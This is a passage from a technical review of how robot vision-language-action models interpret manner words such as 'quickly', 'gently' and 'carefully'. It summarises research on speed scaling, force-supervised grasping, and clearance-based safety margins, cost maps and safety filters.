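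"Slowly" would be harder. A recording may be long because the robot moved slowly or because it dropped something and had to start again, and Ai and colleagues note that faster runs often contain fewer mistakes. Asking for a long run could therefore make the robot fumble. Also asking for high quality and no mistakes might prevent this, but Ai and colleagues don't test it, since their standard settings always specify a fast run.

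### Changing signals inside the model

Retraining takes a lot of computing power. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for speed controls that a trained VLA already contains. Many of its layers add up contributions from thousands of neurons:

output = Σ fᵢ · wᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activity of neuron i, which depends on the input, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers. Because a VLA is built from a language model, researchers can check which words each wᵢ makes more likely. For one neuron in a version of π0, a predecessor of π0.5, the top words include "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Häon and colleagues selected groups of such neurons by hand and set their activity to a fixed value α, whatever the input.

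They first tried this in simulation with OpenVLA, another VLA, on ten long tasks. The hand's movements were 27.73% larger on average with the "fast" neurons forced on than with the "slow" ones. The difference varied greatly with the number of neurons and the value of α, from slightly negative (smaller movements with "fast") to 149%. Because the test compared "fast" with "slow", it doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

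A test on a real arm suggests that the "slow" neurons affected movement more than the "fast" ones. Häon and colleagues trained the π0 version on 120 recordings of the arm moving a toy seal to a plate at three speeds, with no speed labels. Artificially activating six "slow" neurons made the predicted movements smaller. Activating six "fast" ones changed little, perhaps because the model's usual motion was already fast. Adding "slow safe" to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the "slow" neurons.

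However, the arm carried out only the unaltered model's movements in this test. At each moment the researchers calculated what every version of the model would do from the same position, which makes the comparison fair. But the test can't show that a robot slowed in this way would still get the seal onto the plate.

The value α also has no physical unit, so setting it to 10 doesn't request any particular speed. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, address this by fitting a formula that predicts a physical quantity, such as the size of the next movement, from the internal signals x:

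prediction = W · x + b

If the prediction is above or below the wanted range, they add the smallest change to x that brings it back to the nearest edge:

change = (edge − prediction) · W / |W|²

If the formula predicts a movement of 12 millimetres and the range ends at 8, the change lowers the prediction by 4 millimetres. It leaves a prediction of 7 millimetres as it is. In tests with π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, the robot kept to the requested ranges better and could still do its tasks, with about 1% more computation.

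This is closer to what a manner word needs, but someone still has to supply the number 8. The range also applies only to the formula's prediction, so it can't serve as a hard limit on the arm itself.

Changing a policy's internal signals can affect more than speed. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers tried to steer a simulated robot towards or away from a particular mug by changing these signals. The robot still headed for its original target, but its path and speed changed. A user who says "quickly" probably doesn't want the robot's hand to take a new path past fragile objects.

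### Reading the word and scaling the motion

Lee and colleagues' system, TempoBridge, uses π0.5's internal signals only to interpret the instruction and leaves them unchanged. It then scales the movements π0.5 has produced.

To recognise speed words, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 task instructions, one starting with "quickly" and the other with "slowly". They ran every version through π0.5's language network and recorded the signal for the speed word after the twelfth layer, a list of 2,048 numbers. They averaged the 30 lists for "quickly" to get a prototype for fast, and the 30 for "slowly" to get one for slow.

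TempoBridge compares each word in a new instruction with both prototypes. If h is the word's list and p a prototype, both scaled to length 1, their similarity is

s = h · p

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A word counts as fast if its similarity to the fast prototype is above a threshold and greater than its similarity to the slow one. The threshold is halfway between the average similarity for "quickly" and the average for words in the plain instructions. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a threshold of 0.6. The same rule applies to slow words. If no word passes either threshold, the robot keeps its normal speed.

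When an instruction asks for both speeds, TempoBridge also has to detect when the first step of the task ends. A small network receives a summary of the camera images, the position of the hand and gripper, and the latest changes in both. Each time π0.5 plans new movements, this network estimates the chance h that the first step has just ended, assuming it hadn't ended before. The chance that it has ended by now is

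F = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hᵣ)

TempoBridge switches to the second speed once F reaches 0.5, and never switches back. With estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, F rises from 0.1 to 0.28 to 0.57, so the switch comes at the third estimate. Lee and colleagues took 40 existing recordings, marked the stretch of each where the first step changed to the second, and trained this network on them.

The last part multiplies the planned hand movement by 1.3 for fast, 1.0 for normal or 0.7 for slow. A 10-millimetre movement therefore becomes 13 millimetres for fast or 7 for slow, while turning and gripper commands stay the same. The commanded speeds for fast and slow differ by a factor of 1.86, but the typical measured factor was 1.58, probably because π0.5 keeps replanning from the hand's current position.

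| | π0.5 alone | With TempoBridge |
|---|---|---|
| **"Quickly" and "slowly"** | | |
| Task success | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Right relative speed, in successful runs | 52.6% | 89.7% |
| Both, in all runs | 48.8% | 82.0% |
| **New speed expressions** | | |
| Task success | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Right relative speed, in successful runs | 53.5% | 80.1% |
| **No speed expression** | | |
| Task success | 95.0% | 94.3% |

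The speed results count a difference of any size in the right direction, but the measured factor of 1.58 means the typical difference was substantial. Most of the drop in success occurred on the ten longest tasks, where success with "quickly" and "slowly" fell from 91.5% to 87.0%.

Lee and colleagues also tested three tasks on a real xArm6 robot: putting a mug on a coaster, an apple in a basket and a block in a box. The robot succeeded in 60 of 67 attempts with TempoBridge and 60 of 66 without it. With TempoBridge, the median speed was higher in the "quickly" step of every task, and swapping the words reversed the pattern. Without it, the differences were smaller and less consistent. On this robot, the multiplier scaled both the joint movements and the motion limits, which would be a bad idea if any of those limits were there for safety.

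TempoBridge uses little of the instruction's grammar. It finds the order of the fast and slow words but doesn't connect them to verbs. "Before slowly placing the mug, quickly pick it up" would come out as slow and then fast, which is the wrong order. If an instruction has only one speed word, that speed applies to the whole task, so "Pick up the mug, then slowly place it on the coaster" would slow down the pick-up as well. "Very quickly" can't make the robot move faster than "quickly" does, because 1.3 is the only fast setting.

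### Is "carefully" a speed word?

The new expressions in the table were "rapidly", "swiftly", "at a slower pace" and "carefully". TempoBridge classified the first three correctly at least 95% of the time, but "carefully" only 57.9% of the time. "Carefully" appeared in 121 of the 268 instructions and accounted for about 51 of the roughly 58 errors.

Slowing down for "carefully" makes sense because braking distance and collision energy both depend on the square of the speed, so at 0.7 times normal speed both fall by about half. Three of Häon and colleagues' six "slow" neurons had top words about safety, and two of their six "fast" neurons had top words about risk, so their real-arm result may be partly about caution.

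But "carefully" can also call for more clearance, which a robot would provide if it treated carefulness as a safety margin. TempoBridge would carry a bowl of soup past a laptop more slowly, but along much the same path. Moving more slowly isn't always safer either, as the hovering hand in *TempoVLA* shows. Häon and colleagues warn that the same group of neurons can represent both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

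Reading "carefully" as slow seems a reasonable start, but the robot should do more than slow down. When the system misreads the word, the robot neither slows down nor leaves extra clearance. The signal for "carefully" also depends on the rest of the sentence, so the word might slow the robot for one task and do nothing for another, which could confuse users. A better design would give "carefully" its own prototype and tie it to clearance as well as speed, if π0.5's signals separate "carefully" from "slowly" well enough.

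### What sets the speed

TempoBridge scales every movement within a step equally, which becomes risky at higher speeds. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried to double the speed of trained policies by skipping some movements and enlarging the rest. Average success on ten simulated tasks fell from 89% to 46%.

Their solution is to enlarge the movements less when the planned path bends, because bends tend to occur around grasping and placing. They measure a bend as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between consecutive movements, which is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a right angle. If I is the sharpest bend in the planned sequence, the factor applied to each movement is

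f = f_bent + (f_straight − f_bent) · exp(−λ · I)

The factor is f_straight on a straight path and approaches the more cautious f_bent as the bend gets sharper, at a rate set by the constant λ. With this change, success returned to 89%, but the robot was only 1.35 times as fast as before, so a user who asked for double speed would not get it.

*RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also varies the speed within a task, but does so before training. A language model receives a description of the scene, the recorded motion and the effect of each possible speed-up on the training data. It then picks a speed-up factor of 1, 1.5 or 2 for each part of the recording. A straight reach through open space might get 2, while a small sideways adjustment just before a grasp might get 1.

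A policy trained on the resulting recordings took 96 steps in a typical successful LIBERO run, compared with 151 for the original policy. The success rate fell from 97.5% to 92.5%, whereas doubling the speed of everything lowered it to 84.6%. On a real arm, the time to stack cups fell from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds, and the policy succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 23 for the original. The user can't change this pace afterwards.

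*RePace* also compares what determines speed in its own approach and in earlier ones, including SAIL, DemoSpeedup and VOLT. The table extends that comparison to the other methods in this section.

| Method | What sets the speed | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | How complex the motion is, or when the gripper opens or closes | As the robot moves |
| DemoSpeedup | Preset rates for segments sorted by how unpredictable the actions are | Before training |
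| VOLT | A factor from the user, for segments that a vision-language model selects | Before training |
| *RePace* | A language model's judgement of each part of a recording | Before training |
| π0.7 | The 15th percentile of recorded lengths | Before the task |
| Häon and colleagues | A group of neurons and a strength that the researchers choose | As the robot moves |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | A numeric range from outside the model | As the robot moves |
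| *TempoVLA* | A number from the user, or GPT-4o's judgement of the scene | As the robot moves |
| FreeSpeed | A number from the user, with smaller changes where the path bends | As the robot moves |
| TempoBridge | The user's speed word, through a fixed multiplier | As the robot moves |

Only TempoBridge starts from a manner word, and the word just selects one of the multipliers that Lee and colleagues chose. They call these "fixed heuristic gains" and made them symmetric around 1 to test whether words could produce consistent differences in speed. Almost any clear difference would have been enough for that test. They didn't ask users how much faster "quickly" should be.

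If the robot follows the multipliers exactly, a movement takes 23% less time at 1.3 but 43% more at 0.7. Evidence about people doesn't point to a single multiplier. The young adults who walked "fast" sped up by a factor of about 1.2, while the older adults in the BRIDGE feeding task increased the spoon's speed to three or four times its slow starting value.

Researchers could find out with *TempoVLA* or FreeSpeed, because both accept a number while the robot is running. They could ask people to turn a dial until the motion looked quick to them, repeat this for several tasks, and use the results in place of 1.3. The results might also expose a hardware problem. If most people chose 1.8, the LIBERO robot couldn't move that fast, because its controller levels off at about 1.6.

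## Force words in robots trained with touch

A VLA's commands already determine how fast the robot moves, so a program can slow it down by shrinking each movement. "Gently" has no such shortcut. If the commands contain only positions, the force depends on what the robot touches. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026), in *ForceVLA2*, write this as

force = Φ(position, velocity, environment)

where Φ describes how the surroundings push back, which the robot doesn't know in advance.

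Small position errors change the force of a grip, just as they do for an arm pressing on a shelf. If a gripper with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre aims to squeeze a plastic cup with 4 newtons, it squeezes with only 2 if the cup is 1 millimetre narrower than the robot estimated, and with 6 if it is 1 millimetre wider. Cameras can easily be wrong by a millimetre, so a robot that commands only positions can aim for a light grip but can't tell whether it has achieved one.

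In *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested π0, which outputs only positions, on plugs and sockets. It pushed a USB plug with 2.41 newtons of force when the instruction said "softly" and 2.68 when it said "hard". With a charger, it pushed harder for "softly" (6.61 newtons) than for "hard" (5.69).

Adding a force sensor isn't enough to make a robot reliably better at tasks that involve contact. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on five real tasks, such as inserting a plug and erasing a board. Plain π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of runs, and two versions that also received force readings succeeded in 40.5% and 37.5%. Force readings are close to zero for most of a recording, so a model can easily learn to make little use of them. The paper's own version succeeded in 66% of runs, partly through extra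 training on small, precise movements and partly by letting the current force adjust how strongly each layer of the network responds.

None of these five tasks involved force words. A robot can learn to insert a plug by feel without being able to push more lightly on request. The most direct way to add that ability is for the policy to output a force as well as a position, and for a controller to apply that force. Li and colleagues built such a policy, and it succeeded in 66% of runs on five other contact tasks, compared with 31% for π0.5. They also changed other parts of the model, so the force output may explain only some of the gain.

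### Making gentle recordings in a simulator

To learn to output force, a policy needs recordings that include forces, and most collections have none. *Tabero* describes a way to produce such recordings without new demonstrations. The researchers replayed LIBERO recordings in a different simulator, using a gripper with touch sensors on its fingertips. Each sensor has a soft pad with an 11-by-9 grid of markers, and the movement of the markers shows how the object presses and drags on the pad.

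The original recordings mostly tell the gripper just to open or close, so the grip hardly varies within a task. To vary it, the researchers changed the two gains of the gripper's PD controller, K_p for the push towards the target and K_d for the braking. Once the fingers have closed on an object and stopped moving, the strength of the squeeze is

F ≈ K_p · δ

where δ is how far the gap between the fingers exceeds its target. The researchers set K_p to 2,000, 500 or 200 newtons per metre, which they call 100%, 25% and 10% force. They reduced K_d in roughly the same proportions, which softens the first impact.

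They then added an adverb to the start or end of each instruction, using "firmly" or "tightly" for replays at 100% and "gently" or "softly" for weaker ones. One resulting instruction is "softly pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket".

Robots dropped more objects when they gripped with less force. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, 60% of replays succeeded at full force, 50% at a quarter of that force and 36% at a tenth. The group of tasks about putting groceries in a basket had the highest success rates, at 84%, 87% and 73%, and the researchers chose nine of its tasks for training and testing policies.

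The labels correspond to gains, however, and the same gain can produce very different forces in different tasks. In the full-force replays of the grocery tasks, the average grip ranged from 23 to 90 newtons. At a quarter of the gain, it ranged from 4 to 24 newtons. "Gently" in one task could therefore mean a slightly harder squeeze than "firmly" in another.

Heavy or slippery objects need a harder squeeze to keep them from slipping, but the formula includes neither weight nor friction. It includes δ, which presumably grows with the object's width, so a wide sponge cake would get a harder "gentle" squeeze than a narrow steel bottle.

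### Predicting a force and producing it

The policy in *Tabero* builds on π0. At each step it predicts seven numbers for the motion of the arm and gripper, and six for the forces on the two fingertips. Training reduces a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = (1/D) · Σ w_d · e_d²

D is the number of outputs, and e_d is the error in output d (strictly, the error in how the model turns random noise into the recorded command). The weight w_d is 1 for motion and 0.1 for force. Including the forces in this sum is called force supervision. If the force weight is zero, the policy still outputs six force values, but training does not push them towards the recorded ones.

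A controller then tries to produce the predicted grip through admittance control. It measures the actual grip as twice the smaller of the two fingertip forces, which avoids counting a sideways push on one finger as a squeeze. It calculates a target and a correction:

F_target = (1 + 0.6) · F_predicted

extra closing = k · (F_target − F_measured), with k = 0.0008

The controller ignores very small corrections, because the gripper can't make them precisely.

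A simplified calculation shows why aiming 60% too high helps. Suppose the policy predicts 4 newtons, the fingers are just touching the object, the gripper's stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, and k, which is 0.0008, is in metres per newton. If the controller aimed for 4 newtons, the grip force F would settle where F = 2,000 × 0.0008 × (4 − F), or about 2.5 newtons, because the correction shrinks as the force approaches the target. Raising the target by 60%, to 6.4 newtons, brings the grip force to about 3.9. In the researchers' tests, accurate tracking needed both the extra 60% and the feedback from the sensors.

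### The cost of a gentle grip

The researchers trained one policy with "gently" at 25% and another with "gently" at 10%. A third policy also learned from 10% recordings, but it had no touch input, and its only gripper commands were open and close. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for "firmly" or "tightly" and the second is for "gently" or "softly".

| Policy | Task success | Average grip (N) | Peak grip (N) |
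|---|---|---|---|
| "Gently" at 25% | 87% / 79% | 31.3 / 8.5 | 61.3 / 19.9 |
| "Gently" at 10% | 86% / 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 | 62.7 / 11.4 |
| "Gently" at 10%, open or close only | 86% / 87% | 35.8 / 34.6 | 65.7 / 65.0 |

The first two policies clearly respond to the words. Cutting the average grip by 73% lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, while cutting it by 89% lowered it by 34 points. The 10% policy would fail almost half the time after a user said "gently", so 25% looks like a much better choice for these groceries.

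These success rates somewhat understate the value of gentle grips, because the simulated objects are rigid. A weak grip can drop the butter, but even a 60-newton grip can't squash it, so the rates reflect the drops but not the main benefit of gripping gently, which is avoiding damage.

The peak grip, calculated as the average of the highest 5% of readings, is 11.4 newtons. That is about three times the average "gentle" grip of 3.7 newtons, so an egg that survives the average grip might break at the peak.

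### Force supervision mattered more than touch input

In the third row of the table, the grip is almost the same for both sets of words. *Tabero* attributes this to the lack of touch feedback. But that policy also had no force output, and the gripper always ran at full stiffness during testing, so the policy could not have commanded a lighter squeeze even if it had interpreted "gently" correctly.

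Another experiment separates the two factors, using the 10% recordings with continuous gripper positions.

| Touch input to the policy | Force supervision | Success, firm / gentle | Average grip, firm / gentle (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% / 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Touch images | No | 37% / 1% | 3.0 / 1.1 |
| Marker movement | No | 40% / 1% | 2.9 / 2.0 |
| Fingertip forces | No | 40% / 1% | 2.5 / 1.8 |
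| None | Yes | 82% / 45% | 30.4 / 3.1 |
| Fingertip forces | Yes | 84% / 49% | 30.3 / 3.4 |
| Touch images | Yes | 87% / 48% | 30.6 / 3.6 |
| Marker movement | Yes | 86% / 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 |

No policy gripped properly without force supervision, whatever touch input it had. With force supervision, even the policy that received no touch input gripped about ten times as hard for "firmly" as for "gently". Adding marker movement as an input raised the success rate for "gently" from 45% to 52%, but the rate was only 31% when the researchers fed the fingertip forces into the part of the network that generates movements.

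The zeros in the first row are probably due to the recordings storing the gripper's position as the actual gap between the fingers. A policy that copies this gap brings the fingers to the object's surface without squeezing, so in this system the squeeze has to come from the force target. The open-or-close policy succeeded in 86% of its runs with neither touch input nor force supervision, so a robot can grasp without touch.

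The *Tabero* conference poster presents touch feedback as essential and calls force supervision critical. *Tacinf*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, draws a more careful conclusion from the same experiment, attributing most of the gain to learning force targets and having a controller that can carry them out. The controller still needs touch to measure the fingertip forces, even when the policy doesn't receive them.

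### "Lightly" and "forcefully"

The researchers also tried two adverbs that were not in the training instructions. The table shows the average grip force in newtons for three versions of the policy, all with force supervision. The fingertip-force version is the one with 31% gentle success.

| Touch input | "Gently", "softly" | "Lightly" (new) | "Forcefully" (new) | "Firmly", "tightly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
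| Marker movement | 3.7 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| Touch images | 3.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 30.6 |
| Fingertip forces | 3.3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 28.5 |

*Tabero* describes the new words as producing intermediate forces that fit their meanings, and takes this as a sign of some "zero-shot compositional understanding", meaning that the policy can interpret force words it never saw in training. The order of the forces supports this, since "forcefully" produced a firmer grip than "lightly" in all three versions. However, the versions share training data and a base model, so they aren't three independent tests.

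The sizes of the forces are much less encouraging. "Lightly" means nearly the same as "gently", but in the marker version it produced almost four times the force. "Forcefully" should be at least as strong as "firmly", but it produced little more than half the force. The forces for the trained words differ by a factor of nearly nine, while those for the new words differ by a factor of 1.25 at most. Getting the order right may not protect a fragile object if the robot applies 14.5 newtons when told to act "lightly".

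Another possibility is that the policy barely recognised either word and used a force between those of its two trained grips. The midpoint between 3.7 and 32.4 newtons is 18.05, almost exactly the force for "forcefully". *Tabero* doesn't report a test of the same instruction with no adverb, or with an irrelevant one such as "today". If that also produced about 16 newtons, the new words would be having very little effect on the force.

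The robot may also have gripped weakly in some runs and strongly in others, which the averages wouldn't show. If it gripped at about 4 newtons in half the runs for "forcefully" and about 32 in the rest, the average would be 18 without any run near that force. The success rates suggest that something was unsteady, since the robot succeeded in only 64% of runs with "forcefully" and 61% with "lightly". A grip that was too weak on average can't explain the failures, because the policy trained with "gently" at 25% succeeded in 79% of runs with an average grip of just 8.5 newtons.

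### From a USB plug to a charger

A harder test of a force word is whether its meaning carries over to a new task. Huang and colleagues tried this on a real robot. They collected demonstrations with a handheld, touch-sensing gripper so that the demonstrators could feel the contact. The robot learned to unplug and insert a USB plug from 100 "soft" and 100 "hard" demonstrations, and to do the same with a charger from another 100 demonstrations without force words.

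Their policy, like the one in *Tabero*, starts from π0 and outputs both positions and forces. Its controller also corrects the position according to the force error, but only when the error is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the arm follows the planned position, so it doesn't constantly make tiny adjustments.

| Instruction | USB plug (N) | Charger (N) |
|---|---|---|
| "Softly" | 0.51 | 4.68 |
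| "Gently" (new) | 0.75 | – |
| "Firmly" (new) | 1.98 | – |
| "Rigidly" (new) | 2.42 | – |
| "Hard" | 2.57 | 9.13 |
| "Harder" (new) | 2.94 | – |

On the charger, "hard" produced nearly twice as much force as "softly", although no charger demonstration had included either word. The difference was much larger than π0's. The result is good evidence that a policy can apply a force word learned on one task to another, at least when the tasks are as similar as these two.

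The forces for "softly" and "hard" differed between the two plugs, and so did the ratio between them. "Softly" on the charger was almost twice as forceful as "hard" on the USB plug, which is reasonable if a charger needs a stronger push. "Hard" was five times as forceful as "softly" with the USB plug but only about twice as forceful with the charger, so an engineer who had measured the forces on one plug couldn't have predicted those on the other.

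The new words also worked better here than in *Tabero*. The force for "gently" was close to that for "softly", and the force for "firmly" was fairly close to that for "hard". "Harder" produced more force than the strongest force word in training, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the model can extrapolate. This evidence is weaker, because "harder" produced 14% more force than "hard", and a gap that size could be chance. π0 ignored the words, yet its force varied by 19% between its weakest and strongest pushes on the same USB plug.

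The robot inserted the USB plug in only 35% of attempts, compared with 90% for the charger. π0 managed 5% and 40%.

Huang and colleagues also tested grasping without force words. After 50 demonstrations with each of six objects, the robot tried two objects it had not trained on. It picked up a blueberry in all ten attempts and a paper box in nine, without visibly deforming them. π0 failed every time with both. A robot like this might need "gently" less often, because its usual grip already suits the object.

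In another experiment, the robot produced its own force instruction. It had learned to wipe a whiteboard from successful and failed attempts, with written explanations of the failures. On a blackboard, its first wipe, at 3.5 newtons, left chalk behind. The model then wrote a correction to use more force, and the robot pressed with 6.7 newtons. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for a version that couldn't review its attempts in this way. Like "slower", "more force" is relative to a reference point, here the failed wipe.

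### From simulation to a real gripper

*Tacinf* uses *Tabero*'s scale for firm and gentle grips and tests the approach on a real robot. The researchers trained policies on simulated recordings of a robot putting a drink carton, a Coca-Cola and some cookies in a basket. They then ran them on a real arm with no further training, 20 times for each object and force level. The table gives the measured grip force in newtons for the four most successful policies, with "firm" instructions first and "gentle" second.

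| Touch input | Drink carton | Coca-Cola | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertip forces, fed to the movement generator | 19.7 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 6.4 | 6.9 / 6.3 |
| Fingertip forces, fed in with the images | 10.8 / 5.7 | 10.0 / 8.3 | 7.6 / 3.1 |
| Marker movement | 20.1 / 10.3 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 18.6 / 10.4 |
| Touch images | 13.1 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 7.0 | 18.9 / 10.6 |

The firm grip was stronger than the gentle one in all 12 comparisons, by a factor of 1.09 to 2.45. Averaged over the three objects, firm grips were about 2.5 to 2.7 times as strong as gentle ones in simulation, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as strong on the real robot.

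Some of the smaller differences may not be real. The fingertip sensors' readings depend on where the object touches them, and the researchers advise using the measured forces only to compare trends. A difference of 0.6 newtons between two grips on the same Coca-Cola is hard to trust, and a user probably wouldn't notice it.

Success rates transferred from simulation much better than forces did. Across eight policies, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.998. But given "firm" instructions, the policy in the first row gripped the cookies with 24.5 newtons in simulation and 6.9 on the real robot. Simulation may therefore be useful for predicting whether a policy will complete the task, but not how hard it will squeeze.

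In this test, the four policies succeeded in 87% to 100% of gentle runs, about the same as in firm ones. This is probably because most of the gentle grips were well above the 3.7 newtons that caused so many failures in *Tabero*.

A separate test measured the controller's contribution on the real robot. Turning off force feedback lowered the robot's score for swiping a card through a slot from 7 out of 10 to 3, and its score for wiping a blackboard to zero.

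Many grippers can't provide this feedback. *ForceBand* (2026), which trains robots using muscle signals from people, describes a commercial Robotiq gripper that controls position reliably but can't sense fingertip force precisely or respond quickly enough to track it. The researchers added touch sensors and had the gripper settle at 5 newtons before it began following the policy's force commands. That starting force may already be too high for picking up a raspberry gently.

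### Who decided what counts as gentle?

The two successful policies in *Tabero* learned different forces for "gently", 8.5 newtons for one and 3.7 for the other. Each policy's force matches its own recordings, and the two differ because of a gain that the researchers chose. "Firmly" is similarly arbitrary, since the 100% setting is the simulator's default for that gripper. As a result, there is no ordinary grip between gentle and firm, and no training example of what to do when the user doesn't mention force.

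*Tacinf* acknowledges part of this problem. It says that the test of unseen words "does not calibrate absolute force magnitudes" and that the aim is to keep the force levels distinct and in the right order. That is a reasonable aim for showing that a policy can respond to force words at all, but it isn't enough for a user with a ripe peach, which a robot could bruise at both levels even if it kept them distinct.

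*Tacinf* compares the policies' predictions with the grip that operators applied when they steered the robot under the same instructions. In simulation, the predicted forces were within 1.4 newtons of the operators' on average. On the real robot, the average difference ranged from 0.9 to 4.1 newtons, depending on the policy. The demonstrations by Huang and colleagues also came from people, who could feel what "softly" was like with the plug in the gripper. In both projects, people provided examples for a robot to learn from, but nobody asked users whether the robot's grip seemed gentle. People differ so much in how hard they press that a few demonstrators can't represent everyone.

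Another approach is to learn from a wider group of people how words relate to forces. For *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025), ten people aged 21 to 32 held the end of a robot arm and acted out 42 phrases, such as "smoothly down forward", while the robot recorded the force. The arm also made random pushes, and the participants chose words to describe them. The participants decided what each phrase meant, but ten young adults are a small group, and the force someone uses to guide an arm may differ from the force they would want it to apply to a peach.

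It would also help to separate choosing the force for a word from producing that force. *VisForce* (2026) describes a policy that takes the desired force as an input, drawn at the fingertips on a camera image. The policy learns to produce a given force, and another part of the system can decide how much force "gently" means. An engineer could then change that amount by editing one number, without new recordings or retraining.

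## "Carefully": clearance and safety margins

Unlike "gently" or "quickly", "carefully" means avoiding a bad outcome, such as a spill or a collision. The robot has to work out what could go wrong before it can choose which action parameter to change.

Soup spills mainly because of acceleration. When a bowl of radius r speeds up with acceleration a, the surface tilts and the soup at the back edge rises by about r · a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a bowl 16 centimetres wide, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared raises the soup there by 0.8 centimetres, and a sudden start can make it slosh about twice as high. A careful robot therefore starts and stops smoothly but can move fairly fast in between.

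A child may step into the robot's path, so passing one carefully means keeping farther away and moving slowly enough to stop. A needle's eye has a fixed size, so the robot can't add clearance when threading it. Care here means accuracy, and if the robot misses, it can try again. Slowing down, TempoBridge's only response to "carefully", would help with the soup and perhaps the needle, but it wouldn't keep the robot farther from the child.

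### A smaller accepted chance of failure

One reading fits all three cases: being careful means accepting a smaller chance of failure. The robot chooses its action parameters θ so that

P(failure | θ) ≤ ε

and "carefully" lowers ε. What counts as failure depends on the task, and so does the parameter that makes it less likely.

Suppose a robot carries a cup past a vase, and its real path differs from the planned one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 1 centimetre. The cup hits the vase if the error towards the vase is larger than the planned clearance d. To keep the chance of that at ε, the robot needs

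d = σ · z(ε)

where z(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability ε.

| Accepted chance of contact | Clearance if σ is 1 cm | Clearance if σ is 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 1% | 2.3 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 0.1% | 3.1 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 0.01% | 3.7 cm | 1.9 cm |

Cutting the chance of contact per pass from 1% to 0.01% takes only 1.4 centimetres more clearance. Even ordinary motion probably needs a chance below 1%, since at 1% a robot that passed the vase ten times a day would hit it about once every ten days.

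The robot can also be careful by reducing its error, as the last column shows. If slowing down halves σ, the robot can pass at half the distance with the same risk. When it threads a needle, the clearance is fixed, so it can only reduce the error. With half a millimetre to spare on either side of the thread, it needs a σ of about 0.2 millimetres to keep the chance of missing to 1%.

The formula also gives a reason to treat objects differently. If an engineer wants the same expected damage from each pass, the robot should be a hundredth as likely to touch an object that costs 100 times as much to replace. Children need a different calculation because they move. If a robot takes half a second to stop and a child can cover 1 metre per second, the child can come 50 centimetres closer before the robot stops, which is much larger than the robot's own error. Safety standards use similar reasoning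 for separation distances.

The very small probabilities may be unreliable, because real errors don't follow a bell curve that far from the average. Suppose the camera misplaces the vase by 10 centimetres once in 1,000 passes, and in half of those cases the vase is actually in the cup's path. That alone gives a 0.05% chance of contact, five times the 0.01% that a clearance of 3.7 centimetres was meant to achieve. Past a certain point, better object detection improves safety more than another centimetre of clearance.

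To use this reading, a robot needs a definition of failure and a value for ε. Most of the research has concentrated on defining failure, a task that suits language models because people have written a great deal about outcomes such as water damaging a laptop.

### Cost maps

A cost map divides the space around a robot into cells and gives each one a number for how undesirable it is to be there. A planner then looks for the path with the lowest total cost. *VoxPoser* (2023) describes an early system in which a language model writes a program to build these maps for each task. An instruction to be careful near a vase can then raise the cost of the cells around it without retraining the robot.

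Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LISN*, applied the idea to robots moving among people. GPT-4o looks at a camera image and the instruction, picks out people or marked areas, and gives each a base cost, a radius R and a decay rate λ. At a distance d within that radius, the cost is

C(d) = C_base · exp(−λd)

With a base penalty of 100 and a λ of 2 per metre, the penalty for passing someone is 37 at half a metre and 14 at 1 metre. GPT-4o takes about 7 seconds per answer, so the robot is steered by a separate controller that takes about 5 milliseconds per step.

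Two of the simulated tasks were to go to a forklift "carefully" and "in a hurry". The robot succeeded in 67% of the careful runs and all of the hurried ones, with no collisions in either. We can learn little about the effect of the word "carefully" from these results, because the careful instruction also told the robot to stay out of areas marked with yellow lines, while the hurried one let it ignore safety signs. The researchers also put the controller's settings for each situation in GPT-4o's prompt, so the model chose from values they had supplied.

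A cost for passing close to a person does not guarantee clearance, because the planner will still choose the close path if the detour has a higher cost. *G2-Nav* (2026) describes a test of vision-language cost maps on a crowded campus, in which a human supervisor paused the robot if it was on a collision course with less than about 10 centimetres of clearance.

### No-go regions and safety filters

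A safety filter treats the margin as a limit. It checks each command from the robot's planner or operator and changes only those that would take the robot somewhere forbidden. Ordinary filters prevent collisions, while newer ones also keep the robot out of certain empty regions, such as the air above a laptop when the robot is holding water.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter of this type for a robot arm. GPT-4o receives the name of the held object and each object in the scene, and answers three kinds of question:

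- Which positions are unsafe, such as above, under or around the other object?
- Does the arm need extra caution near it?
- May the hand rotate?

For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". The system fits a smooth shape around the laptop and stretches it upwards to the top of the arm's reach. It then defines a number h that is zero on the boundary of this shape and grows with distance from it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

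rate of fall ≤ h², or ≤ ¼h² with caution

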